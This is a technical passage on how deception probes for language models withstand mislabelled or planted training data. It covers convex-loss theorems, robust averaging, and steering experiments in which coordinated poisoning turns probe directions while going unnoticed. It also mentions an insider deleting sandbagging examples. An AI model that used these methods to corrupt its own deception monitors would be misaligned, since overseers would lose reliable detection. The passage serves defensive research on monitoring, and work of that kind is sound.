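Developers fit most deception probes by minimising a convex loss, usually the logistic loss, over the whole training set. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so standard software finds the best fit quickly. This procedure has no step for handling wrong examples, and their effect depends on how the clean data are distributed. With an unfavourable distribution, a training set in which 5% of the examples are wrong can reverse the probe's direction. If the classes are well separated and every kind of example is common, the same procedure provably tolerates a fixed fraction of reversed labels.

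### How one example pulls on the fit

Let z = y(w·x + b), where y is +1 for "deceptive" and −1 for "honest" as before, so z is positive when the probe's prediction matches the label. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). The hinge loss, the other common choice, is max(0, 1 − z).

The fitting procedure reduces the loss by moving w in small steps. Each example contributes p·y·x to the step, where p is the steepness of the loss at that example's z. An example labelled "deceptive" therefore moves w towards its activation, and one labelled "honest" moves w away from its activation. The fit is finished when these contributions cancel out.

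| z | Hinge steepness | Logistic steepness |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

The steepness of the logistic and hinge losses never exceeds 1, so if activations have length at most 1, no example can pull on the probe with a strength above 1, however wrong the probe is about it. The squared loss has no such cap. But the steepness of the logistic and hinge losses falls as the probe becomes more confident in an example's label. Clean examples that the probe classifies well therefore pull weakly or not at all, while a contaminated example that contradicts the fit pulls with almost full strength.

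At w = 0 and b = 0, the loss has the same slope for every example, so a gradient descent step on w points along the sum of y·x. For balanced classes, this is the difference-of-means direction.

### Data that defeats every convex loss

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with all points on a line. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are correctly labeled and lie at a small distance M from zero, deceptive ones on the right and honest ones on the left. The other 50 lie at distance 1 and are mislabeled. When the probe's weight w is 0, the clean examples pull it in the right direction with a total strength of 950M, and the mislabeled ones pull it the other way with a strength of 50. If M is below 50/950, or about 0.053, the mislabeled examples pull harder. Because the loss is convex, its minimum then lies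 on the wrong side of zero, and the probe misclassifies every clean response.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that such data exists for any convex loss and any contamination rate above zero. An adversary who can only flip labels can cause the failure if 50 of the clean responses already lie at distance 1. At η = 25%, M only has to be below one third. A difference-of-means probe fails on the same data because its direction is the one in which the loss falls fastest at w = 0.

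The example works because the clean responses lie so close to the boundary. A margin of γ rules this out by requiring every clean activation to be at least γ from the separating plane, with activations scaled to length at most 1. Let ν be the fraction of training examples that the best plane gets wrong or that lie inside its margin. Ben-David and colleagues showed that minimising the hinge loss then gives an error below

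ν(1 + 1/γ),

measured on the contaminated distribution. They also showed that for any convex loss, some data forces an error of at least half that amount, up to a maximum of 50%. At γ = 0.1 and ν = 1%, the hinge loss's worst-case error is therefore between 5.5% and 11%. At ν = 5%, it is at least 27.5%, and the upper bound of 55% is useless. The lower limit for the logistic loss also grows in proportion to 1/γ when the margin is small, but for the squared hinge loss it grows with 1/γ².

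Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, proved a similar limit for the error on clean data. No method that minimises a convex loss can guarantee an error of at most ε on every dataset with margin γ once the rate of malicious noise reaches 16εγ. The proof covers ε and γ up to 1/8, and it still applies when the method uses the usual regularisation penalties on large weights.

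The construction uses a small group of clean examples that provide only weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of the responses are an unusual kind of lie, with activations that extend only 0.1 along a direction in which the other clean responses don't vary. Together they pull w along this direction with a strength of 10. If an attacker plants eleven examples labelled "honest" at distance 1 along the same direction, these pull w the opposite way with a strength of 11. A probe without the constant b then misclassifies all 100 lies, so contamination of about 1% causes an error of about 10%.

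Long and Servedio also give an algorithm that does not minimise a convex loss. It combines many majority votes among randomly chosen planes and tolerates more noise by a factor of about √log(1/γ). At γ = 0.1, this factor is only about 1.5, ignoring constants.

Logistic and hinge-loss probes can fail even when the adversary can change only the labels. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) constructs two-dimensional data with a margin on which minimising any convex loss gives an error proportional to η/γ, up to one half, where η is the maximum flip rate and γ is the margin. The flip rate in that construction varies between examples. If every example has the same flip rate and there is a margin, a suitable convex loss works.

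### Dense pancakes

In Long and Servedio's construction, the fitted classifier misclassifies a small group of examples because too few clean examples support that group. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) builds on this observation to give a condition under which ordinary hinge-loss minimization succeeds.

After we multiply each activation by its label y, a correct probe gives every clean example a positive score. For any direction, the "pancake" around an example is the slab of points whose scores along that direction are within τ of the example's own. A pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean training examples. The data satisfies the dense pancakes condition if, in every direction, all but a small fraction β of fresh clean examples have ρ-dense pancakes.

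How much harm the bad examples can do depends on how closely their vectors y·x line up in direction. Talwar measures this by the hereditary sum norm H, which is the length of the longest vector obtainable by summing y·x over a subset of the bad examples.

Suppose the developer minimises the hinge loss over n examples, allowing only weight vectors w of length at most 1/γ, and that τ is at most γ/2. Talwar's theorem guarantees an error of at most β on fresh clean data if

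(1 − η)ργn > 2H.

As long as the inequality holds, the guaranteed error β doesn't depend on the contamination rate η and can be much smaller than η. The worst-case limits for arbitrary data don't apply, because they depend on ambiguous groups that a margin and dense pancakes rule out.

The theorem is consistent with Long and Servedio's result. In their construction, the small group is a fraction 2ε of the clean data and has no neighbours along the relevant direction, so ρ is only 2ε. Planted examples can make H as large as ηn, and the inequality then fails once η reaches about εγ.

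### Why the pulls cannot balance

The proof assumes that the fitted probe misclassifies a fresh clean example with a dense pancake, and derives a contradiction.

The misclassified example has a score of zero or less. Every clean training example in its pancake scores at most γ/2 higher along the direction of w. Since w has length at most 1/γ, these neighbours have z of at most ½, where the hinge loss has a steepness of 1. There are at least (1 − η)ρn of them. Each is on the correct side of the true plane by at least γ, so each pulls w towards the true direction with strength at least γ. The other clean examples never pull w away, and the bad examples pull with a combined strength of at most H. If the clean pull exceeds H, the pulls can't cancel, so w was not the minimum.

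When w has reached its maximum length, the pulls no longer have to cancel, because a net pull along w can't make it any longer. Talwar therefore compares the pulls along the part of the true direction perpendicular to w, where each neighbour contributes at least √(γ² − τ²), or about 0.87γ when τ = γ/2. The only clean examples outside the pancake that could pull the wrong way have z above 1, where the hinge loss is flat and the pull is zero.

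### Planted examples and reversed labels

An attacker who can choose activations will place all the bad examples at the same point, at distance 1. Their vectors then add up perfectly, so H = ηn and the condition becomes

(1 − η)ργ > 2η.

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this requires η < 0.05/2.05, or about 2.4%, so the probe in the running example would tolerate 24 planted responses out of 1,000. The detailed version of the theorem replaces the factor of 2 with 1/0.87, which raises the limit to about 4.2%, still below 5%. Under that version, tolerating 5% requires a margin of about 0.12, and tolerating 25% requires a margin of about 0.77, which is very large for activations of length at most 1.

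The limit is much lower for a rare kind of lie. If one kind makes up 5% of the clean data and has no other neighbours in some direction, ρ is 0.05 for those examples, and the simple inequality allows only two planted responses in 1,000.

An adversary who can only reverse labels has to use the activations already in the dataset, and these point in many different directions. Fifty vectors of length 1 in random directions have a sum of length about √50 ≈ 7, compared with 50 if they all point the same way. The adversary can do better by choosing which labels to reverse, but only to a limited extent. For clean data made up of log-concave clusters with average squared score at most 1/d in every direction, Talwar shows that reversing m labels gives

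H ≤ C(√m + mμ + m·log(2n/m)/√d),

where μ is the greatest length of any cluster's average activation and C is an unspecified constant.

The last term explains why the tolerated fraction doesn't have to shrink in high dimensions. Suppose the margin γ is a fixed multiple of 1/√d and the cluster averages are similarly short. The clean examples' pull is then proportional to n/√d and the reversed labels' pull is roughly proportional to m/√d, so whether the inequality holds depends mainly on the ratio m/n. But planted examples pull with strength m, so the fraction of them the probe can tolerate shrinks in proportion to γ.

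Talwar's result for reversed labels puts the tolerated rate at an unspecified constant times the smallest of

1/3, γ/(2μ) and γ√d/log(γ√d).

At d = 8,192 and γ = μ = 0.1, the three values are 0.33, 0.5 and 4.1, so the rate is a third of that constant. Setting C = 1 in the bound on H, with n = 20,000 and ρ = 0.5, gives a rough idea of the actual rate. At η = 5%, the adversary reverses 1,000 labels. The three terms are then 32, 100 and 41, so H is at most about 172, while the simple inequality allows up to 475. If the adversary planted 1,000 examples instead, H would be 1,000. Under these assumptions, the probe would tolerate about 14% reversed labels, or 24% by the detailed version of the theorem. But if C were 3, even 5% would exceed what the simple inequality allows.

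The largest of the three terms comes from μ. If all activations shared a large offset, so that μ was close to 1, the second of Talwar's three values would fall to 0.05. A developer can reduce the μ term by subtracting the overall mean activation before fitting. Reversed labels don't affect that mean.

The training set also has to be large enough for the dense pancakes of the clean distribution to show up in it in every direction. Talwar's bound for this is

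n ≥ (8/ρ)·(d·log(1 + 2/τ′) + log(1/β′)),

where τ′ and β′ are small increases in τ and β. At d = 8,192 and ρ = 0.5, with τ′ = 0.025 and β′ = 1%, this comes to about 576,000 examples, and the density in the sample may be only half that of the distribution.

Randomly projecting the activations to about 1/γ² = 100 dimensions would reduce the figure to about 7,100, ignoring constants. But in 100 dimensions, the typical score along a direction is about 0.1 rather than 0.01, so reversed labels line up much better with that direction and lose much of their disadvantage compared with planted examples. The running example's 1,000 responses are too few with or without the projection.

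### Applying the theorem to logistic regression

The proof requires a loss that is flat above z = 1, but the logistic loss is never flat. Its steepness at z = 2 is still 0.12, so hundreds of well-classified examples could together shift the fit in the wrong direction. Talwar truncates the loss by holding it constant once z passes 1. The truncated loss is still convex, and to implement it the developer only has to ignore the gradients of examples with z above 1.

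The proof also requires a steepness of at least 1 for every z up to ½. The logistic loss has a steepness of only 0.38 at z = ½, so it has to be multiplied by about 2.65. This raises its maximum steepness to 2.65, which increases the influence each bad example can have by the same factor. For planted examples with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the detailed version's limit falls from 4.2% to about 1.6%.

Standard logistic regression, as in Apollo's recipe, does not truncate the loss, and it penalises long weight vectors instead of capping their length. A penalised fit of length N also minimises the loss among all vectors of length at most N, so Talwar's argument can still apply with a penalty if the loss is truncated, N is at least 1/γ, and the pancakes are thin enough. A strong penalty may make the weight vector shorter than 1/γ, and the probe then behaves more like a difference-of-means probe.

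### Reweighting the examples

The weak point of the ordinary hinge loss is that planted examples can all pull in the same direction. Shen adds a step that limits this. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard activations that are much longer than clean ones should be.
2. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the fraction of bad examples. They must also keep the weighted average of the squared scores below a limit σ̄² in every direction.
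3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over vectors w of length at most 1/γ.

Like the filter for robust averages, the second step uses the fact that planted examples that line up in one direction also increase the spread in that direction. Once the weights keep the spread below σ̄², the bad examples have a combined pull of at most σ̄√ξ·n. For short cluster averages, σ̄ is proportional to 1/√d, so planted examples have almost as little influence as reversed labels, and the tolerated rate no longer has to shrink with the margin.

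Shen's theorem assumes that the clean data is an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, whose averages have length at most 2γ. It guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

γ ≥ 16·log(2/ε)/√d,

η ≤ 1/2³²,

n = 2¹⁷·d·log⁴(8d/(εδ)).

For d = 8,192, 2¹⁷·d is about 1.07 billion. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the logarithmic factor multiplies this by about 72,000, giving 77 trillion examples. The margin must be at least 0.53 for ε = 10% and 0.94 for ε = 1%. The tolerated noise rate is one example in 4.3 billion, so one wrong response in 1,000 is more than four million times that rate.

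These numbers come from a proof that uses generous approximations at many steps. The theorem gives no guarantee at 5% contamination, but the algorithm may still work there. Shen writes that "little effort was made to optimize the constants" and that the rate could be improved slightly, but not to near one half with this approach. The theoretical advance is that the tolerated rate stays fixed as the dimension grows and the margin shrinks.

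The rate is small largely because allowing 64 clusters means each may contain only a small share of the data. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, use the same approach and state a rate of 1/2²⁸, which the last inequality in Shen's proof also seems to allow. They estimate that choosing the constants more carefully would raise the rate to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or one example in 2,048 for two clusters and one in 51,200 for ten.

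At realistic dimensions, Talwar's analysis of the plain hinge loss gives a better guarantee even against planted examples. Shen's proof includes a more general condition that doesn't fix the number of clusters:

ρ ≥ 16·(1/(γ√d) + r/γ + 1)·√η₀,

where r is the maximum length of a cluster average and η₀ is the tolerated rate. With d = 8,192, ρ = 0.5 and γ = r = 0.1, η₀ is about 0.022%, compared with 2.4% from Talwar's simple inequality. At this density, Shen's bound would be the better one only for margins below about 0.001. For ε = 10%, the theorem allows a margin that small only if the activations have more than two billion entries.

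### Limits of checking only the variance

Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, attributes the small rate partly to Shen's use of a variance test for outliers. Suppose the clean scores along some direction have mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker plants one example in 10,000 at a distance of 100. The planted examples add 100²/10,000 = 1 to the variance, so they can pass Shen's test, which allows twice the bound for clean data. The average fourth power of the scores is small for clean log-concave data, but the planted examples add 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000 to it, so a test of fourth powers would expose them.

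Li proves that testing higher powers increases the tolerated rate, but never beyond ρ/4, or 12.5% at ρ = 0.5. It also takes a lot of computation. For fourth powers, the standard method uses a matrix with a row for every pair of activation entries, or about 33.6 million rows at d = 8,192.

The test also affects the required margin. In Shen's theorem, a lower error requires more widely separated data, but the developer can't choose how separated the data is. Li shows that methods of this kind can reach a lower error only with a wider margin or tests of higher powers. The result covers only methods that check a fixed set of averages once. A filter that repeatedly removes examples and checks again might avoid this limit, and Shen suggests filtering followed by an ordinary hinge-loss fit as a promising alternative.

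Zeng and Shen instead reduce the number of examples required. They assume that the true direction has at most s nonzero entries, and restrict the fit to approximately sparse directions. The requirement is then proportional to s²·log⁵ d instead of growing with d itself. For s = 10 and d = 8,192, s²·log⁵ d is about 5.9 million, not counting the constant factor, so even a probe that uses only ten entries of each activation would require far more data than a typical deception dataset contains.

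### Filtering the gradients

Robust mean estimation can also protect the fitting procedure directly, because each step of the fit uses an average of the examples' gradients. Robust gradient descent replaces this average with a robust estimate at every step. Sever, a 2019 algorithm, starts from a finished fit. It applies the same kind of filter used in robust mean estimation to the examples' gradients, refits the probe to the remaining examples, and repeats both steps until it finds no more outliers.

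An example's gradient depends on both its activation and its label, so a planted example with an ordinary activation but the wrong label can have a gradient that stands out. Shen's weighting step, by contrast, doesn't use the labels.

These methods assume that the gradients of clean examples have limited variance in every direction. For a logistic probe, this follows from a similar limit on the activations, because the steepness of the loss never exceeds 1. According to Shen, earlier methods of this type also rely on a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes gradually as w changes. The logistic loss is smooth, but the hinge loss has a corner at z = 1.

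What the methods typically guarantee is a small average gradient or a nearly minimal loss on clean data, not a low classification error. Talwar's argument can connect the two, because it also works for a fit whose gradient is merely close to zero. If σ² limits the average squared score in every direction, a robust estimate of the gradient has an error of some constant c times σ√η. The probe should then classify examples with dense pancakes correctly when

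ργ > cσ√η.

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = σ = 0.1, this would allow 25% contamination if c were 1, but less than 3% if c were 3.

On a small dataset, a lightly regularised probe can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. All the gradients are then close to zero, and the mislabelled examples no longer stand out. The developer would have to regularise strongly or compress the activations first, so that the probe can't fit the wrong labels and their gradients stay large.

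## Experiments with deliberately corrupted activation data

The theorems guarantee little or nothing for a dataset of 1,000 responses with 5% contamination, so a developer has to rely on experiments. No published experiment appears to have corrupted part of a deception probe's training set and measured the damage. The closest is a control in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned to give wrong answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.495 to 0.500, which is chance. Shuffling balanced labels makes about half of them wrong at random, which leaves no information in them, so every probe should fail. The control doesn't show how well probes work when 5% or 25% of the data is corrupted.

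Researchers have run more informative experiments on steering vectors, which they compute the same way as difference-of-means probes, and on probes for properties other than deception.

### What steering experiments can show about probes

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activation over responses that show some behaviour, such as seeking power, and its average over responses that don't. A probe multiplies an activation by this vector to detect the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple α of the vector to the model's activations, typically with α = +1 to induce the behaviour and α = −1 to suppress it.

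If corrupted data changes the vector's direction, both steering and probing can get worse. If it only shortens the vector, steering weakens unless α increases, but a probe still ranks responses in the same order, so steering results overstate the harm to the probe's AUROC. Steering results can also understate the harm, because a slightly wrong direction may steer well enough but still make a probe miss many deceptive responses at a strict threshold.

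Many deception probes use logistic regression instead, but strong regularisation brings most linear classifiers close to the difference of means. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) found that the difference of means and strongly regularised least squares had similar error rates on synthetic data. The steering experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to strongly regularised probes but a poor guide to lightly regularised ones, which can fit individual wrong labels.

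### Corrupting 800 training pairs

Anderson and colleagues experimented on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, all open models. They steered each model towards six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, trying to survive and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without. They computed each steering vector from 800 pairs and kept the other 200 for testing. They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs and repeated each experiment three times.

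Their main measure was how strongly the steered model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, averaged over the test questions. They chose α using the clean vector and kept it fixed when they corrupted the data, so a shorter vector counted as worse steering.

In a preliminary test, the researchers added artificial activations that were not computed from any text. These made up 30% of the data and were placed in a random direction, far enough away to turn the vector by a chosen angle. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but results varied widely between runs, and moderate turns often did little damage. An attacker who can only submit text has less freedom, because the model must compute each planted activation from some text. The main experiments kept to that limit.

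All three kinds of corruption in the main experiments have a simple expected effect on the average. Let v be the clean vector and u the vector that the corrupted pairs would give on their own. If a fraction η of the pairs is corrupt, the measured vector is

(1 − η)v + ηu.

For random text, the researchers replaced responses with strings of random characters of similar length. The random text is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels and u is zero. For swapped labels, u = −v, which gives the same factor, 1 − 2η, as random label flips. For coordinated corruption, they inserted pairs from one of the other five behaviours, so u is that behaviour's steering vector.

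The table shows the formula's predictions, assuming that sampling noise is negligible and that u and v are equally long in the coordinated cases. The cosines, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, are the ones Anderson and colleagues report for particular pairs of behaviours.

| Corruption | Length kept along v, η = 20% | η = 40% | Turn, η = 20% | η = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
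| Random text | 80% | 60% | 0° | 0° |
| Swapped labels | 60% | 20% | 0° | 0° |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 67% | 33% | 13° | 42° |
| Unrelated behaviour (cosine −0.12) | 78% | 55% | 14° | 36° |
| Similar behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 96% | 92% | 7° | 15° |

Random text hardly changed the vector's direction and shortened it somewhat, and steering usually survived even at 40% contamination. Swapped labels changed the direction even less but shortened the vector much more. For most behaviours, steering became significantly worse once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. Anderson and colleagues point out that a developer who could retune α would avoid almost all of this damage.

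Random swaps harm a probe mainly by adding sampling noise. With 40% of the pairs swapped, the formula for random flips implies that the 800 pairs contain about as much information as 32 clean ones. Since the direction barely changed, a few dozen clean pairs are probably enough to find it on these datasets. Deception may be harder, because this study used behaviours that the researchers had already confirmed they could steer.

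Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect. When the inserted behaviour's direction was roughly opposite to that of the intended behaviour, steering towards the intended behaviour weakened and the inserted behaviour became more common. This happened, for example, when the inserted behaviour was resisting correction and the intended one was coordinating with other AIs. When the two directions were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent. In several cases steering towards the intended behaviour improved, perhaps because the mixed data represented a broader set of related concepts, but the vector still became clearly biased towards the inserted behaviour.

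Most results were similar across the three models. In a few cases, inserted examples weakened the intended behaviour in the two larger models without strengthening the inserted behaviour. Other measures, including a language model's ratings of free-form answers, mostly agreed with the main measure but were noisier.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering tolerates corruption of up to 10–20% of the training data but can deteriorate sharply beyond that. The same percentages need not apply to a probe. Suppose that scores within each class are normally distributed, that activations vary equally in every direction, and that the class averages are 3 standard deviations apart. A probe with the right direction then has an AUROC of 0.98 and detects 75% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Rotating the probe's direction by 13° lowers the detection rate only to about 73%, but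 rotating it by 42° lowers the rate to 46%, although the AUROC is still 0.94.

A probe whose direction has been turned by contaminated data may also react to an unrelated behaviour. When 40% of the pairs come from such a behaviour, the formula gives a probe direction whose cosine with that behaviour's direction is 0.48. If the behaviour is harmless and common in ordinary use, the probe would raise false alarms. Testing the probe only on the behaviour it is supposed to detect would not reveal this.

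Corrupted steering can be equally hard to notice. The steered models' scores on a set of 100 general-knowledge questions changed little, and Anderson and colleagues warn that an inserted behaviour may go unnoticed because the main one still works. A determined attacker does not necessarily need to corrupt 10–20% of the data. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found that small optimised edits to a steering dataset could turn the vector in a harmful direction while preserving the intended behaviour.

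### What robust averaging recovered

Anderson and colleagues then replaced the two plain averages with robust ones. The Lee-Valiant estimator, which discards or gives less weight to the points farthest from a rough centre, was the most consistently effective. With random text, steering was indistinguishable from steering with clean data up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, steering was nearly as good as with clean data except at 40% corruption. The estimator also had almost no effect on uncorrupted datasets, so using it as a precaution did little harm.

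Much of this improvement would not help a probe. With swapped labels, the Lee-Valiant vector was longer than the plain average's vector but pointed in roughly the same direction. Adding random text had hardly changed the direction of the plain average's vector, so there was little to correct. Restoring the vector's length is unnecessary if the developer later sets the probe's threshold on clean chat.

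The Lee-Valiant estimator is more useful to a probe when the corruption changes the vector's direction. When the inserted behaviour was opposed to the intended one, the estimator largely removed the corruption's effect on both. It was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. In one example, the researchers corrupted wealth-seeking data with power-seeking examples, and the Lee-Valiant vector was closer to power-seeking than the plain average was. The estimator had treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as the outliers.

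That failure is worrying for deception data because the most likely contaminants include role-play, sincere mistakes and sycophantic answers, which can all closely resemble deception. Nobody has tested whether a robust estimator would keep these contaminants and discard real lies.

The other robust methods did worse than Lee-Valiant, and most gave almost the same result as the plain average. One was median of means, which Lee-Valiant uses to find its rough centre. Another was quantum entropy scoring, which is related to the filter and looks for points that are extreme along many high-variance directions at once. It often found no outliers. The researchers also tried taking a robust average of the differences between the two activations in each pair, but this usually removed less of the corruption's effect than averaging each class separately.

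By contrast, several of the same methods had worked almost perfectly when Anderson and Phillips tested them on synthetic Gaussian data with few points. Like the filter, quantum entropy scoring needed a threshold corrected for small samples. With 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% contamination, the correction reduced its error from 20.8 to 1.04, about the error from averaging only the clean points.

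Median of means also did well in those tests, though it got worse at high contamination rates. Lee-Valiant did poorly against a tight group of outliers when the clean data had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. When the standard deviation was 5, it nearly matched the average of the clean points until contamination approached one half. A method's rank on one synthetic distribution therefore does not reliably predict its rank on another, or on real activations.

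Anderson and colleagues give two likely reasons why most methods failed on steering data: the clean activations are not Gaussian, and there are fewer examples than dimensions. To examine the second, they repeated some experiments with an expanded dataset of 8,268 examples, using 8,068 for training. The results varied less between runs but were otherwise much the same, and Lee-Valiant still removed only part of the harm from corruption. Anderson and colleagues conclude that small samples are not the only problem.

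Even 8,068 examples is far fewer than the theorems require. It is about twice the number of dimensions for activations with 4,096 entries, a typical size for models like these. The Gaussian guarantee at η = 20% requires around 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. But the corrected methods had worked on synthetic data with as many points as dimensions, and even with fewer, so the shape of the data seems to be a more important reason for the estimators' unreliability than the number of examples. If so, collecting more examples of the same kind would not make these estimators reliable.

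The scale of the activations may matter too. Quantum entropy scoring stops when no direction has more variance than clean data should have, and its threshold is set for clean data with a variance of 1 in every direction. With 800 points and 4,096 dimensions, the corrected threshold is about 13. If a layer's activations are small, the variance of even badly contaminated data could stay below that threshold. In their tests with unknown variance, Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data before applying the threshold. A developer should do the same, although a single scale factor can't correct for activations that vary far more in some directions than in others.

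Anderson and Phillips also simulated an adversary who only deletes data, removing the points most extreme in some direction. No estimator beat the plain average, and in most settings none matched the average of the original data. Robust averaging would therefore be little help against an insider who removes all the sandbagging examples from a dataset.

### Random flips in 113 probing datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how wrong labels affect actual probes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper tests whether probes built on these features cope better with difficult data than probes built on raw activations.

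They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an answer to a question about a common misconception is true. In most experiments, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token, using at most 1,024 examples. For the label-noise experiment, they flipped a random share of the training labels, from 0% to 50% in steps of five percentage points, and tested the probes on correct labels.

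The sparse-autoencoder probe did not do meaningfully better on average than ordinary logistic regression at any flip rate. It had the higher AUROC on many individual datasets, but it performed poorly as the noise increased. Restricting the probe to supposedly meaningful features therefore provided no general protection against random errors. The experiment didn't include errors that depend on the example, which are common in deception data.

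Kantamneni and colleagues usually trained several kinds of probe and selected the one with the highest AUROC on validation data. In this test, label noise also corrupted the validation labels, so they compared one logistic regression with one fixed sparse-autoencoder probe instead.

Random flips make such a selection unreliable without favouring any particular probe. With balanced classes and a flip rate η in the validation set, the expected AUROC is

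½ + (1 − 2η)(A − ½),

where A is the AUROC on correct labels. At η = 25%, probes with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would appear to have 0.725 and 0.70. The better probe still comes out ahead on average, but the gap has halved. A validation set of 205 examples, a fifth of 1,024, measures each of these values with a standard error of about 0.035. With clean labels, the standard error is about 0.02 and the gap is twice as large.

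Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of probes. In the earlier example, a script labelled all fiction as deceptive, and the resulting difference-of-means probe gave honest stories higher scores than ordinary lies. Measured against the script's labels, that probe has an AUROC of 1, while a probe with the correct direction has 0.83 because it gives low scores to honest fiction, which the script labelled deceptive. Measured against correct labels, the first probe has 0.75 and the second has 1. A developer who selects by validation score on the script's labels would choose the worse probe, and a larger validation set from the same source would make that mistake more certain.

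The same problem affects the choice of layer, regularisation strength and robust estimator, so a small trusted set may be more useful for choosing between probes than as extra training data.

One of the 113 datasets turned out to have many wrong labels of its own. CoLA labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that their probes' classifications differed from its labels on sentences such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", which it labels grammatical. They had three large language models classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. In the dataset's original validation, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so errors by the language models may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

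The researchers then trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority verdicts. The probes were about as accurate as the original labels. If enough labels are flipped at random, a good probe should be more accurate than its labels, because the errors average out. These probes weren't, which suggests that either the errors had a pattern or grammar was hard for the probes to learn.

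On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, a classifier using a single autoencoder feature was more accurate than a probe using 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the whole activation. The simpler classifiers may have reproduced fewer of the labelling errors because they had fewer adjustable weights. But all three had about the same overall accuracy, so the single-feature classifier must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences.

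### Probes trained on a handful of deceptive examples

How many wrong labels a probe can tolerate also depends on the size of its smaller class. Developers may have thousands of examples of a model behaving well but only a few confirmed cases of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using Llama-3.3-70B on the honesty benchmark MASK and Gemma 2 9B on a collection of spam emails.

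With 1 to 10 dishonest examples, training on 340 honest examples worked better than training on an equally small number. For the five best probes, the larger honest set raised the average AUROC by 0.055 and the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate by 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 dishonest examples, the gain in AUROC was only 0.007. On spam, the pattern was similar when the test emails came from the same collection. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered the catch rate by about 3 percentage points. Schnoor and colleagues make the related point that concept vectors can depend strongly on a rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept.

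Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test wrong labels, so the effect of such errors has to be inferred. If one of three examples labelled dishonest is really honest, 33% of that class is contaminated, although only one label in 343, or 0.3%, is wrong overall. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would badly underestimate the problem, because the study's linear probes gave both classes equal total weight, so each of the three examples would count as much as about 113 honest ones.

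If one of the three examples in the dishonest class were a typical honest response, the expected signal of a difference-of-means probe would fall to two thirds, while the noise would stay the same. By the same reasoning as for random flips, the three examples would then be as informative as about 1.3 correct ones. However, a single response is rarely typical, and its topic or style would have a one-third weight in the class average.

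Such an error is quite likely at the rates that audits have found. If each dishonest label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among three is 14%. At 25%, it is 58%, and the chance that most of the three are wrong is 16%. Robust averaging can't help much with three points, because there is no reliable majority to compare an outlier with. Reading three transcripts carefully takes little time and is probably the best defence available with so few examples.

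Generating more examples from the existing ones would not fix a wrong label. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails modelled on real ones. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but a tenfold or twentyfold increase made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. Probes that compare an activation with each class's average got significantly worse. If one of three original examples were mislabelled, the examples modelled on it would probably be mislabelled too. The contamination rate would stay near 33%, but the mislabelled examples would resemble one another and look less like outliers.

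## Whether deception data meets the theorems' assumptions

The guarantees depend on the properties of the clean data as well as on how many examples are wrong. Most of them assume that one plane separates honest from deceptive activations, that neither outliers nor a few directions dominate the activations, and that the probe will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Some also require a clean reference sample or an upper limit on η. Published experiments support separation within a single dataset fairly well but give less support to the other assumptions, and measurements on many open models contradict the one about outliers.

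### One plane for many kinds of deception

For each of ten deception datasets, Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a plane nearly separates the classes in each of those nine.

The margin theorems assume slightly more. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.993 puts about 4% of clean responses on the wrong side of the best threshold. Talwar counts these responses as bad examples, which adds their share to both η and the guaranteed error. In the running example, 5% contamination would become about 9%, or more once clean responses inside the margin are also counted.

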